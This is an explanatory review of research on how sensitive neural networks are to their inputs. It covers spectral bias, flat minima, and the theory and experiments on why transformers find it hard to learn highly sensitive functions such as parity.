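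### Transformers and LSTMs on text

For text, Vasudeva and colleagues used two tasks in which a network decides whether two sentences (MRPC) or two questions (QQP) mean the same thing. They trained an LSTM and a transformer with RoBERTa's architecture, both from scratch and with the same number of layers. On MRPC, noise in one token changed the LSTM's answer about one time in seven and the transformer's about one time in 500. On QQP, it changed the LSTM's answer about one time in 11 and the transformer's about one time in 33.

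A version of RoBERTa that doesn't use softmax to compute its attention weights had slightly lower sensitivity, at 0.001 on MRPC and 0.02 on QQP. The paper suggests that softmax pushes attention toward a few tokens, which makes the network's answer depend more on each of them.

The LSTM was most sensitive to tokens near the end of the text. This fits the way it works, because a token's effect has to survive every later update of the LSTM's memory. If each update preserved 95 per cent of the existing memory, only about 8 per cent of a token's contribution would be left after 50 more tokens.

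RoBERTa produces its answer at a special starting token, which attention connects directly to every token in the text, however far away. The model's sensitivity was fairly even across the text, apart from a peak at that starting token.

Vasudeva and colleagues also tested a transformer with GPT-2's design, in which each position can use only itself and earlier positions. It was less sensitive than the LSTM but more sensitive than RoBERTa, and it reacted more to recent tokens than RoBERTa did. Since GPT-2 has no recurrence, processing text in one direction may explain some of the LSTM's emphasis on recent tokens.

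### Why was there no gap on film reviews?

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs from scratch to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using 67,349 short texts from SST and 22,156 longer reviews from IMDB. Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures, as it had on random bit strings, but transformers did not end up less sensitive than LSTMs. The researchers list this among the results that do not support their hypothesis.

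Different methods of measurement probably can't explain all of the discrepancy. Bhattamishra and colleagues used three measures. The first replaced each word with random words and counted how often the predicted label changed. The second made the same replacements but recorded how far the predicted probabilities moved. The third added noise of variance 15 to one word's embedding at a time and counted how often the label changed. Vasudeva and colleagues later used almost exactly this third method, with the same variance.

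The main difference is that Bhattamishra and colleagues did not mention applying layer normalisation first, so differences in embedding size could have hidden a real gap. But embedding size does not matter when whole words are replaced, and the measures based on word replacement did not show lower sensitivity in transformers either. Transformers may be better at withstanding artificial noise but no better at withstanding changes of real words. Replacing words in MRPC and QQP would test this.

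A more promising explanation is that some tasks are easier to learn than others. A network can often judge a film review by adding up the positive and negative words. Both architectures may learn roughly this rule, in which case they would compute similar functions with similar sensitivity. Deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is harder to learn from scratch, especially from the 4,076 training pairs in MRPC. A network may memorise many of these pairs, and inductive bias would then have more influence on the function it learns, as in the experiments with random labels.

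The smaller gap on QQP, which has about 90 times as many training pairs as MRPC, fits this explanation. The amount of data can't be the only factor, because IMDB has far fewer examples than QQP and showed no gap. The length of IMDB reviews may also matter, since an LSTM that has largely lost the early part of a long review will be insensitive to most of its words, which lowers its average sensitivity. That wouldn't explain the result on SST, where the texts are short.

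Comparing the sensitivity of networks trained on random labels with that of networks trained on true labels would directly test whether the task matters. Bhattamishra and colleagues showed that both architectures can fit about 65,000 SST examples even when the labels are random. If transformers have lower sensitivity whenever networks must memorise, the sensitivity gap between the architectures should appear with random labels and disappear with true ones.

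### Large language models

All the text comparisons above used small networks trained for a single task. Bhattamishra and colleagues also measured a pretrained RoBERTa on SST. It was less sensitive and more accurate than the transformers and LSTMs they had trained from scratch. Pretraining may therefore lower sensitivity beyond what the architecture alone does, although the pretrained model was also larger.

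Haris and colleagues made the most direct recent measurements, studying GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B on texts of 256 tokens. They found that a few tokens have most of the influence, that the first and last tokens consistently have the most, and that no token has zero influence. The importance of the first token matches a known tendency of language models to direct a large share of their attention to it, whatever it is.

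Their sensitivity-based bounds on the weight at degrees 15 and above also give a rough estimate of average sensitivity. If the squared weights add up to 1, multiplying each bound by 15 gives about 0.05 for GPT-2, 0.6 for Gemma-2B and 2.9 for RoBERTa. Parity on 256 bits would have an average sensitivity of 256.

These values are very low, but the lowest, GPT-2's, may simply mean that the output Haris and colleagues measured was nearly the same for every input. Average sensitivity counts all the weight outside the constant term at least once, so if GPT-2's average sensitivity is 0.05 on the usual definition, at least 95 per cent of its weight must be on the constant term.

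Haris and colleagues did not compare these models with recurrent networks of similar size and training, so we can't tell from their measurements whether the transformer design causes the low values. The models are also small. Even Gemma-2B has only about two billion parameters, and there is no comparable evidence here for the much larger models now in use.

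## Why would gradient descent favour smooth functions?

The update rule of gradient descent contains no term for sensitivity, so any bias toward smooth functions must arise indirectly. Networks may learn the low-degree parts of a target function faster than the high-degree parts. When the training data don't fully determine the function, low-degree solutions may also need smaller weights. Finally, large training steps may let a network settle only in flat regions of the loss, and the functions found there may be smooth. None of these explanations is specific to transformers.

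### Fast and slow components

Rahaman and colleagues found that networks fit the low frequencies of a target function before the high ones, and in 2019 they named this spectral bias. Xu and colleagues found this independently, as Dolean (2026) recounts in *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*.

The usual explanation begins with the effect of a single training step. Let e(x′) be the network's error at a training input x′, and let ∇f(x′) be the vector of derivatives of its output there with respect to the parameters. With squared loss and step size h, gradient descent changes the parameters by −h · Σ e(x′)∇f(x′). If the step is small, the output at any input x changes by about

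−h · Σ K(x, x′) · e(x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The function K, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much correcting the answer at x′ also changes the answer at x. K normally changes during training, but in an extremely wide network each parameter moves so little that K stays practically constant.

With a constant kernel, every step multiplies the list of errors by the same matrix, I − hK. Error patterns that are eigenvectors of K keep their shape and only shrink. Each step multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue λ by 1 − hλ.

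Suppose the error consists of two such patterns of equal size, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and the step size is 0.5. The fast pattern, with eigenvalue 1, halves at every step, while the slow one shrinks by half a per cent. The fast pattern falls to about 0.1 per cent of its original size in ten steps, and the slow one takes almost 1,400. If training stops after 100 steps, the network has learned the fast pattern completely but only about 40 per cent of the slow one. This produces a bias towards smooth functions if the smooth patterns are the fast ones.

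### Learning speeds on bit strings

For bit strings with values ±1, the patterns are the parities χ_S, where χ_S(x) is the product of the bits of x at the positions in S. In a fully connected network, K(x, y) depends only on the number of positions where x and y agree. Let z be the string that has +1 where x and y agree and −1 where they differ. Then χ_S(y) = χ_S(x) · χ_S(z), so averaging K(x, y) · χ_S(y) over all y gives χ_S(x) times a number that depends only on the size of S. Every parity is therefore an eigenvector, and all parities of k bits share one eigenvalue, μₖ.

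Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, proved that these eigenvalues satisfy

μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …

Vasudeva and colleagues extended the result to transformers with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. A network in this regime never learns a parity of more bits faster than a parity of fewer bits, as long as the two bit counts are both even or both odd. (The sentence introducing their proposition says the eigenvalues "do not decrease" with degree, but it should say "do not increase".) Since average sensitivity is the average degree weighted by the squared Fourier coefficients, learning low degrees first also means learning less sensitive functions first.

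This is a weak bias for several reasons. The inequalities allow ties, and Yang and Salman found that every odd-degree eigenvalue is the same for a 32-layer network on seven-bit inputs with large random weights and an S-shaped activation, when training adjusts only the last layer. The theorem also doesn't compare even degrees with odd ones, so a parity of 41 bits could in principle be faster to learn than a parity of two. There are also far more high-degree parities. On 40 bits there are 40 parities of one bit and 91,390 of four, so the four-bit parities could have eigenvalues a thousand times smaller and still contribute more to the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues than the one-bit parities do.

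Yang and Salman have a stronger result for long inputs. If the network is fixed as the input length d grows, μₖ falls roughly in proportion to 1/d^k. On 40 bits, each additional bit in a parity would then slow learning by a factor of about 40, ignoring constants that depend on the network.

Neither result explains why transformers end up less sensitive than other networks, because the inequalities are the same for fully connected networks and for transformers with linear attention.

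### Does spectral bias survive in real training?

The theory assumes very wide networks, a constant kernel and inputs that cover all bit strings evenly. Yang and Salman tested its predictions by training ordinary ReLU networks (a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero) on polynomials of 128-bit inputs, with various degrees. The networks generally did better on degrees that made up a larger share of the kernel's total, although the relationship was loose. The kernel therefore helps predict how networks of normal width behave, at least on evenly distributed bits.

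With other inputs, the data can determine which components a model learns fastest. Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, trained models to turn one curve into another by solving a simple physics equation. For a linear model, they show that the error in each wave component shrinks at a rate equal to that wave's variance in the training inputs. When the variance of wave k was k⁻⁴, the model learned the tenth wave 10,000 times more slowly than the first. When all waves had equal variance, it learned them at the same speed.

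They also found that the usual evidence for spectral bias can mislead. In their nonlinear dense network, trained at ordinary width with the Adam optimiser, the remaining error was about the same size at every frequency. The high frequencies looked badly learned only because they made up so little of the correct solution that the same error was relatively large.

Changing the architecture or the loss can also weaken or reverse the bias. Dolean studied shallow ReLU models in which training adjusts only the output weights. Confining each hidden unit to a small window of the input reduced the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning rates from 190,000 to 4.5. With a loss that penalised errors in the function's slope, the same change made the models learn high frequencies faster than low ones. Gradient descent therefore favours whichever components have large eigenvalues, and these need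 not be low frequencies. No theorem here shows that these components have low sensitivity for photographs or text.

### Low-degree answers on unseen inputs

The kernel affects how fast the network learns each component and, when the data don't determine the whole function, which function it learns. Starting from zero output, gradient descent with a constant kernel ends at the function that fits the data and has the smallest value of Σ f̂(S)²/μₖ, where k is the size of S. Slow components have a smaller μₖ, so the same weight on them adds more to this sum, and the network uses them only if fitting the data requires it.

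*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies what networks do when a region of the inputs is missing from training. It describes a function by its degree profile, which lists the sum of its squared Fourier coefficients at each degree, from highest to lowest. For example, the three-bit majority function, ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃, has the profile (¼, 0, ¾, 0). Of two functions, the one with less weight at the highest degree where their profiles differ has the lower profile.

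Suppose that training includes no input on which x₁ and x₂ are both −1. Then (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is zero on every training input, and adding any multiple of it to majority gives another perfect fit. Adding ½x₃ times this product cancels the three-bit term and leaves

½x₁ + ½x₂ + x₃ − ½x₁x₃ − ½x₂x₃,

whose profile is (0, ½, 3/2, 0). No other perfect fit has a lower profile. On the two missing inputs, majority is −1. The low-degree function gives 1 when x₃ = 1, which has the wrong sign, and −3 when x₃ = −1.

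This example also shows that a low-degree function need not be the least sensitive one. If we keep only the sign of the output, the low-degree function has an average sensitivity of 1.25, less than majority's 1.5. But if we count squared changes in the real-valued output, its average sensitivity is 2.5, and the least sensitive completion would instead output ½ and −½ on the missing inputs. If a network is biased toward low-degree functions, the sign of its output may therefore be less sensitive while the output itself varies more.

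Abbe and colleagues proved that random features models learn the function with the lowest profile. These models are networks with one hidden layer in which the hidden weights keep their random starting values and training adjusts only the output weights. The proof covers targets that depend on a fixed number of bits, in the limit of long inputs and many hidden units. Random hidden units correlate very little with high-degree parities, so representing a parity of k bits requires output weights with a squared length of order d^k, where d is the number of input bits. For 40 input bits, d^k is 40 for a parity of one bit and 64,000 for a parity of three. Gradient descent started from zero output weights finds the shortest weights that fit the data, so it favours low-degree functions where the data allow.

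This argument depends on the activation function. One that squares its input gives single bits no advantage over pairs, and with ReLU the preference is weaker than in the main theorem. Abbe and colleagues also proved that two kinds of linear network, when their initial weights are small, learn to ignore a bit that never changes during training. The proofs cover only linear targets and a single unchanging bit.

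For transformers, the evidence is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on every 15-bit string outside a held-out region. When the target was the parity of two bits, x₀x₁, and the held-out inputs were those with x₀ = x₁ = −1, the transformer learned a function close to x₀ + x₁ − 1, the low-degree solution. It also came close to the low-degree solution on two more complicated targets. Fully connected networks had a weaker preference for low-degree solutions and kept part of the high-degree term, which larger learning rates could increase. Unlike the kernel inequalities, this result distinguishes transformers from another architecture.

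Not all transformers show this preference. In the main experiments, every position could use information from every other. Abbe and colleagues also tested a version with GPT-2's one-directional attention and no information about each bit's position. They trained it on the parity of two bits out of 16, holding one of the two constant. In most of the eight arrangements they tested, it learned the single-bit answer. But the two-bit term had a coefficient of 0.55 when the two bits were the first two and the first was constant, and 0.47 when they were the last two and the last was constant. Restoring the position information reduced the largest two-bit coefficient to 0.17.

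The preference can also disappear when the input has no irrelevant bits. A transformer trained on the parity of four bits, with one bit held constant and no other bits in the input, almost recovered the true function. When the input had a few extra bits, it learned the low-degree function instead. Most natural inputs have many irrelevant parts, so this exception may matter little in practice.

### Flat minima and the linear model

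A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the parameters barely affect the network, and sharp if they affect it a lot. Vasudeva and colleagues measured sharpness by adding Gaussian noise δ to the parameters θ and averaging the change in output over the noise and the training inputs:

sharpness = E |Φ(θ; x) − Φ(θ + δ; x)|.

Other researchers use the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its trace adds up the loss's curvature over all the parameters.

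Sensitivity is about changes to the input, but inputs and parameters multiply each other inside a network, so a change to one can imitate a change to the other. Vasudeva and colleagues illustrate this with the linear model Φ(θ; x) = θ · x. Adding Δx to the input changes the output by θ · Δx. Now leave the input alone and change the weights by

Δθ = (θ · Δx / ‖x‖²) x.

The output changes by Δθ · x = (θ · Δx / ‖x‖²)(x · x) = θ · Δx, the same as before. For example, if θ = (3, 1) and x = (2, 1), adding 0.1 to the first input raises the output by 0.3, and so does adding (0.12, 0.06) to the weights.

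In a linear model θ · x, the derivative of the output with respect to the weights is x, whatever the weights are, so noise in the weights has the same effect on every linear model of the same data. Doubling all the weights makes the model twice as sensitive to its input but leaves its sharpness unchanged. The identity therefore does not show that smooth linear models are flat. If flatness favours smooth functions, it must be because the network has more than one layer.

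### From flat minima to smooth functions in deep networks

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, derived a link for deeper networks from the first layer alone. That layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁. Let v be the gradient of the network's output with respect to the product W₁x. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input is W₁ᵀv, and the gradient with respect to W₁ is vxᵀ, which has length ‖v‖ · ‖x‖. It follows that

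‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W₁ f‖.

If the network fits every training example exactly under squared loss, the trace of the loss's Hessian equals the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to all parameters. The average squared input gradient at the training examples is then at most ‖W₁‖²/min ‖x‖² times the trace, where W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix. At a flat minimum, where the trace is small, the function must therefore be smooth near the training data, provided that the first layer's weights are not too large. A smooth function does not guarantee a flat minimum, because later layers can still make the minimum sharp.

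The condition on the first layer seems to hold in practice. In a fully connected network trained on pictures of clothing, Ma and Ying found that the norm of W₁ rose from 1.03 to 2.27 and then levelled off. In this network and in a convolutional one trained on CIFAR-10, solutions with small parameter gradients also had small input gradients. Larger learning rates and smaller training batches reduced both kinds of gradient.

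Ma and Ying say that the argument covers convolutional networks and transformers. But these networks apply the same first-layer weights at many positions, so the gradient with respect to those weights is a sum whose terms can cancel. For example, if f = w(x₁ − x₂) and x₁ = x₂ = 1, the derivative with respect to w is zero, while the input gradient is (w, −w). The inequality fails in this case, although the parameters of later layers may make up for it in a full network. The correlation in the convolutional network suggests that such cancellation was not a serious problem there.

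Exact fitting is a stronger assumption than minimal average loss. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives a counterexample to a published guarantee that flatness implies robustness to input changes. Three training examples all have the input x = 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0, so the best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. The average loss is then at its minimum, but the individual losses are not, because their gradients cancel only when averaged. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on an example with label 1 by more than 210 times what the guarantee allows.

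Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy loss, which never reaches zero and can become flatter as the function becomes more sensitive to its input. In the earlier example of two classes whose scores differ by 5, doubling the scores doubles the function's sensitivity but cuts the main part of the loss's curvature by a factor of more than 36.

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) tries to extend the linear argument to general networks by matching each input change with a parameter change that has the same effect on the output. For a single input, this is usually easy because the network has so many parameters. It is harder to keep the parameter change small, which is necessary because flatness only describes how the loss responds to small changes.

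### Why training would end in flat minima

Near a minimum where the loss has curvature λ in some direction, a gradient step of size h multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − hλ. If hλ is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away than it started. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent therefore cannot settle where the curvature in any direction exceeds 20.

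Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. This randomness makes it even harder to stay in sharp minima. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that the randomness limits the sum of the curvatures to 2/h, where h is the step size, however many parameters the network has. Ma and Ying's limit grows with the number of parameters. For a network with a million parameters and a step size of 0.1, their limit is 20 million and the newer one is 20.

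Large steps should then lead to smooth functions, and two papers prove this directly for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) shows that, for one-dimensional inputs, flatness limits how much the function's slope can vary within the range of the data. A network trained with typical step sizes therefore cannot fit every noisy label. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) derives a smoothness limit for inputs with many dimensions. Both limits get stricter as the step size increases.

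But the limit can be extremely loose when inputs have many dimensions. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) considers inputs spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Flatness restricts a bend in the function at distance t from the centre with a strength proportional to (1 − t)^(d+2). For d = 40, the restriction halfway to the edge is about 2 × 10⁻¹³ times as strong as at the centre. Nearly all the volume of such a ball lies close to its edge, so the function at a flat minimum can vary sharply where most of the data are. Real images may avoid this problem if they occupy a much lower-dimensional part of the input space. Ma and Ying's guarantees also work well in that case.

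Another line of work studies the training steps rather than the minima. Finite training steps act like a mild penalty on parameter gradients, and *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (2021) argues that the layered structure of networks passes this penalty on to input gradients. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, call the average squared input gradient the function's geometric complexity. They use theory and experiments to argue that many common practices keep it low, including penalties on large weights, penalties on sharpness and the choice of starting weights. If they are right, flatness may be only one of several causes of smoothness.

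### Do sensitivity and sharpness move together?

Vasudeva and colleagues tested the connection between sensitivity and sharpness by training a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on sensitivity. The penalty was the squared difference between the network's outputs for an image and for the same image with noise in one random patch. With the penalty, their measure of sharpness fell from 39.2 to 9.0.

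Part of this fall could reflect smaller outputs. A network can reduce the penalty by shrinking all its scores, which lowers the measured sharpness by the same factor without changing any prediction. Vasudeva and colleagues also counted how often noise in the parameters changed the prediction, a measure that shrinking the scores does not affect. It fell from 53 to 40 per cent, a much smaller improvement. The experiment also shows that making a network less sensitive can make it flatter, which is the reverse of the proposed mechanism.

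*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) reports evidence for and against the proposed link. On artificial data, a tighter boundary between two classes led to sharper minima, even when the network classified everything correctly. This fits the link, because a network with a tight boundary must change its output over a short distance. But in convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on photographs, common methods for improving generalisation often led to sharper minima and made the networks more robust to corrupted images. One of these methods was sharpness-aware minimisation, which was designed to find flat minima.

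The choice of sharpness measure can affect such comparisons. Multiplying one ReLU layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten doesn't change the function, but it can greatly change the curvature of the loss. Mason-Williams and colleagues mainly used measures designed to be unaffected by this kind of rescaling, so it is unlikely to explain their results. Sharpness and sensitivity to image corruptions can therefore move in opposite directions in real networks, whatever their relationship to test accuracy.

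Step size alone also fails to explain the low sensitivity of transformers on CIFAR-10. ConvMixer was far more sensitive than the small vision transformer, although their learning rates were close and ConvMixer's limit on sharpness, 2/h, was therefore not much higher. Flatness could explain this gap only if sensitive functions lay in sharper minima in transformers than in other networks. Hahn and Rofin prove part of this, showing that on long inputs a transformer can compute a highly sensitive function only at a very sharp minimum.

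## Why are highly sensitive functions hard for transformers to learn?

A transformer can compute parity, but training rarely produces one that does. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) set the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that it computed parity correctly for strings of up to 1,000 bits. When they trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads from random weights, the networks did not learn the task, and trying many other settings did not help. Recurrent networks learn parity easily and stay correct on strings longer than any in their training set. Something about the transformer must therefore make the right weights hard to find.

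### One bit among many

An attention head takes a weighted average of vectors, one from each of the n positions. It computes the weights from a score for each position, and they add up to 1. If every score lies between −A and A, no single weight can exceed e^(2A)/n. With A = 1 and 1,000 positions, that limit is about 0.7 per cent. Flipping one input bit changes one of the vectors, so the average changes by an amount of order 1/n.

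Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that if a transformer's operations outside attention are smooth, flipping one bit of an n-bit input changes the vector that gives the answer by at most a constant divided by n, where the constant depends on the weights. This makes parity hard because flipping any bit changes the correct answer. On long inputs, the network must give strings that differ by one bit nearly the same output probabilities, so its loss approaches that of guessing. A recurrent network can avoid the problem by storing the parity so far and switching it whenever it reads a one, so the effect of an early bit never fades.

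Hahn proved a stronger result for hard attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. Fixing a small share of the bits can direct the heads' attention to those bits, so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits, however long the string is. Flipping one of the ignored bits changes the parity but not the output, so such a transformer cannot compute parity. It can still check whether a string is all ones, because one head can attend to a zero if there is one.

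For ordinary attention, the result limits only the network's confidence, and a probability of 0.5001 for the right answer still counts as correct. The argument also applies to the function that returns the first bit, because flipping that bit must change the output. Transformers learn this function well, so a limit on the effect of one bit can't fully explain why highly sensitive functions are hard to learn.

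### A transformer that computes parity

In Chiang and Cholak's construction, an extra token precedes the string, and the final vector at that token gives the answer. Let n be the number of positions, including position 0 for the extra token, and let k be the number of ones in the string. In the first layer, a head attends equally to all positions, which computes k/n. The feedforward network at position i compares this with i/n, which is part of the position's encoding, and marks position k by outputting 1/n if i = k and 0 otherwise. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones. The first head's average minus the second's is positive if the marked position is odd and negative if it is even.

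The network's answer is always correct, but only by a small margin. When n is even, the output has magnitude 2·tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly each of the two heads weights its positions over the others. With c = 1 and n = 100, the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.50004.

Layer normalisation can make the network confident. It replaces a vector y by

(y − mean(y)) / √(σ²(y) + ε),

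where σ²(y) is the variance of the vector's entries and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε = 0, the vector (s, −s, 0, …, 0) comes out with the same length however small s is, and only the sign of s matters. Chiang and Cholak used this to make the right answer as confident as they liked at any length. Real implementations use a positive ε, commonly 0.00001, which limits the magnification to about 316. With a positive ε, their network again became less certain as the strings grew. Hahn and Rofin credit layer normalisation with making parity expressible, but in this construction it only adds confidence, since the answers are correct without it.

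The construction needs extremely accurate weights. One weight, whose correct value is 1, multiplies k/n. If it is 1.02 and the string has 50 ones, the network marks position 51 instead of position 50 and gives the wrong answer. With 500 ones, a value of 1.002 causes the same mistake. When Chiang and Cholak varied this weight, the loss oscillated so rapidly that gradient descent would have difficulty finding the correct value. Their result covers only their own solution, and another arrangement of the weights might tolerate larger errors.

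### What it takes to express parity

The construction also uses a positional encoding, i/n, that depends on the input length, which is unusual in practice. Later constructions avoided this but needed other unusual features, such as hard attention and layer normalisation with ε = 0. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) showed that four layers are enough without any of these features. Its transformer uses ordinary attention and no layer normalisation, and it works whether or not positions can attend to later ones. It also finds the position whose number equals the number of ones and checks whether that position is even or odd. The positional encodings grow with the position, which allows attention scores large enough to pick out one position among n. The 1/n limit requires bounded scores, so it does not apply here.

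They also proved that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity. In one layer, each bit adds its own term to the numerator and denominator of the attention average, so every number that a head produces is a ratio of two linear functions of the bits. The rest of the computation has a fixed size, so the answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of fixed degree. By a theorem of Kane, such a function has an average sensitivity of at most √n times a power of log n, whereas parity has an average sensitivity of n. The bound is nearly tight, because one layer can compute majority, which has an average sensitivity of about 0.8√n. Chiang and Cholak computed parity with two layers, so two is the minimum.

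Parity is also easy to build from functions that transformers learn well. Hahn and Rofin point out that a string has an odd number of ones exactly when, for most of its ones, more than half of all the ones are at or before that position. With five ones, this is true of the third, fourth and fifth, which is most of them, but with four, it is true only of the third and fourth, which is exactly half. Parity can thus be computed by nesting one majority vote inside another. A theory of what transformers can express would therefore make parity look hardly more difficult than majority, even though parity's average sensitivity grows much faster.

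### How layer normalisation magnifies one bit

Hahn and Rofin explain the difficulty by examining how small changes in weights affect a transformer that computes a sensitive function. Attention dilutes the effect of each input bit, so the network must magnify it, either with large weights or with layer normalisation, which can divide by a very small number when the entries of a vector are almost equal.

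Suppose that flipping a bit changes a two-number vector from (0.001, −0.001) to (−0.001, 0.001). Layer normalisation with ε = 0 turns these vectors into (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which makes the difference between them 1,000 times as large. Now suppose that a small change in the network's weights adds (0.01, −0.01) to both vectors. They become (0.011, −0.011) and (0.009, −0.009), and layer normalisation turns both into (1, −1), so its output no longer depends on the bit.

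The normalisation factor at position i in layer k is

N = 1 / √(σ²(Y) + ε),

where Y is the vector just before normalisation. Hahn and Rofin take the largest value of 1 + N over all positions in each layer and multiply these values together across the layers. The product, Blowup(x), limits how much layer normalisation can magnify a small difference on its way through the network when the input is x. (The added 1 only simplifies the proof.)

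A large blowup is fragile because it requires the entries of a vector to be nearly equal, and a random change is unlikely to leave them that way. For the entries to have a standard deviation below a small number r, the vector must lie within a distance proportional to r of one whose entries are all equal. After a random change to a vector of d numbers, the probability that it lies this close is proportional to r^(d−1). With d = 128, halving r makes this about 10^38 times less likely.

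### Large weights or a large blowup

Their first main result, Corollary 5, states how much magnification a function needs:

C · E[Blowup(x)²] ≥ as_n(f) / √(n log n) − H/n.

Here f is the function the transformer computes on strings of n bits, as_n(f) is its average sensitivity, E is the average over all such strings, and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The constant C measures the size of the weights and of the token and position vectors. If the right-hand side grows with n, the weights or the blowup must grow too.

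For parity, as_n(f) = n, and the right-hand side is approximately √(n/log n), which is about 4.7 for 100 bits and 33 for 10,000 bits and grows without limit. For the function that returns the first bit, the average sensitivity is 1 and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. It also shrinks for majority, but more slowly. A separate bound for individual strings shows that majority needs blowup of order n^(1/4), up to a logarithmic factor, on nearly balanced strings or their neighbours. These strings are too rare to force the average up.

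The proof treats the first layer differently from the others, so the result does not wrongly rule out the first-bit function. A first-layer head can use very large scores to put its attention on ones anywhere in the string. If the string is all zeros, turning any bit into a one shifts the head's attention to that bit. But a typical string already has about n/2 ones, which share the attention. Hahn and Rofin show that for all but a tiny share of strings, the effects of all n possible flips on a first-layer head's attention add up to at most order log n, however large the scores. First-layer scores therefore do not enter C, and a first-layer head can focus on one chosen bit without increasing it.

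Large scores in later layers can make C enormous, because C contains the exponential of 4d times a sum of norms of the attention matrices. In the two-layer, 128-dimensional networks that Hahn and Rofin trained, a norm of 1 in the second layer makes this factor e^512, or about 10^222. With C that large, the inequality allows parity without unusual blowup at any length that anyone could test. The inequality shows how the requirement grows with length but gives no useful number for a real network.

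### Sensitive transformers are easily broken

The second main result, Theorem 6, concerns sharpness, here the average squared change in the output when the parameters θ move by a distance ρ in a random direction Δ:

L_ρ,n(T) = E_x E_Δ (T_θ+Δ(x) − T_θ(x))².

T_θ is a transformer with L layers and vectors of d numbers, where d is greater than 12L, and its outputs lie between −1 and 1. The theorem is

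lim_ρ→0 liminf_n→∞ L_ρ,n(T) ≥ liminf_n→∞ as_n(T_θ)/(2n) − L · exp(−Ω(d)).

The liminf is the lowest level a quantity keeps returning to as n grows. The last term shrinks exponentially as the vectors get longer. If the outputs are exactly +1 and −1, the 2 disappears.

We fix the size of the parameter change before letting the strings grow, and this order matters. At any fixed length, a small enough change may be harmless. But however small the change is, its average effect on a highly sensitive function is substantial once the strings are long enough.

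For parity, as_n/n is 1, so the lower bound is close to 1. On average, the altered network is therefore no closer to parity than a network that outputs 0 for every string, whose average squared difference from parity is 1. For a function whose average sensitivity stays near n/2, such as a random function, the bound is about ½. For majority and the first bit, as_n/n tends to zero, so the theorem sets no minimum sharpness.

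The proof has two main steps. The first shows that a random parameter change almost always removes the extreme blowup and leaves a function whose average sensitivity is at most of order n^(½ + 6L/d) · √(log n). The condition d > 12L makes 6L/d less than ½, so this bound grows more slowly than n. The second step shows that a function with much lower sensitivity than the original must also give different answers. For parity, the squared Fourier coefficient of a function g on the parity of all n bits is at most as(g)/n, where as(g) is the average sensitivity of g. If as(g) is much smaller than n, this coefficient is close to zero and g is almost uncorrelated with parity.

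This suggests why training fails. Gradient descent cannot settle where the curvature of the loss exceeds 2 divided by the step size (see the previous section). Hahn and Rofin conclude that the curvature at a parity solution grows without limit as strings get longer, so any fixed step size would eventually be too large. But the theorem only shows that the minimum is narrow, and a narrow minimum can still have a flat bottom. Even then, training would have to reach a very small region of the parameter space.

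### Tests on short strings

Hahn and Rofin tested these predictions with two-layer transformers, training each network on strings of a single length between 4 and 30 bits. The targets were parity, majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits. They trained ten networks for each function and length and discarded those that did not fit the target. To measure sharpness, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the parameters.

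| Function | Average sensitivity | Lower bound on sharpness for long strings | Measured rise in sharpness per extra bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | n | close to 1 | 0.050 |
| Majority | about 0.8√n | 0 | 0.0018 |
| First bit | 1 | 0 | 0.00006 |
| Mean | 1/n | 0 | −0.00002 (not significant) |

Sharpness rose with input length about 28 times as fast for parity as for majority, and for parity it was near the theoretical limit of 1 by about 30 bits. The functions rank in the same order by sharpness as by average sensitivity. In a separate experiment with much smaller networks and longer strings, sharpness again increased with length for majority but changed little for the first bit and the mean.

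These experiments also show that transformers can learn parity when all the strings have the same modest length. Training used about ten million random strings, less than 1 per cent of all 30-bit strings, so the successful networks cannot have just memorised the answers. The analysis leaves out failed runs, so it does not show how often training succeeded.

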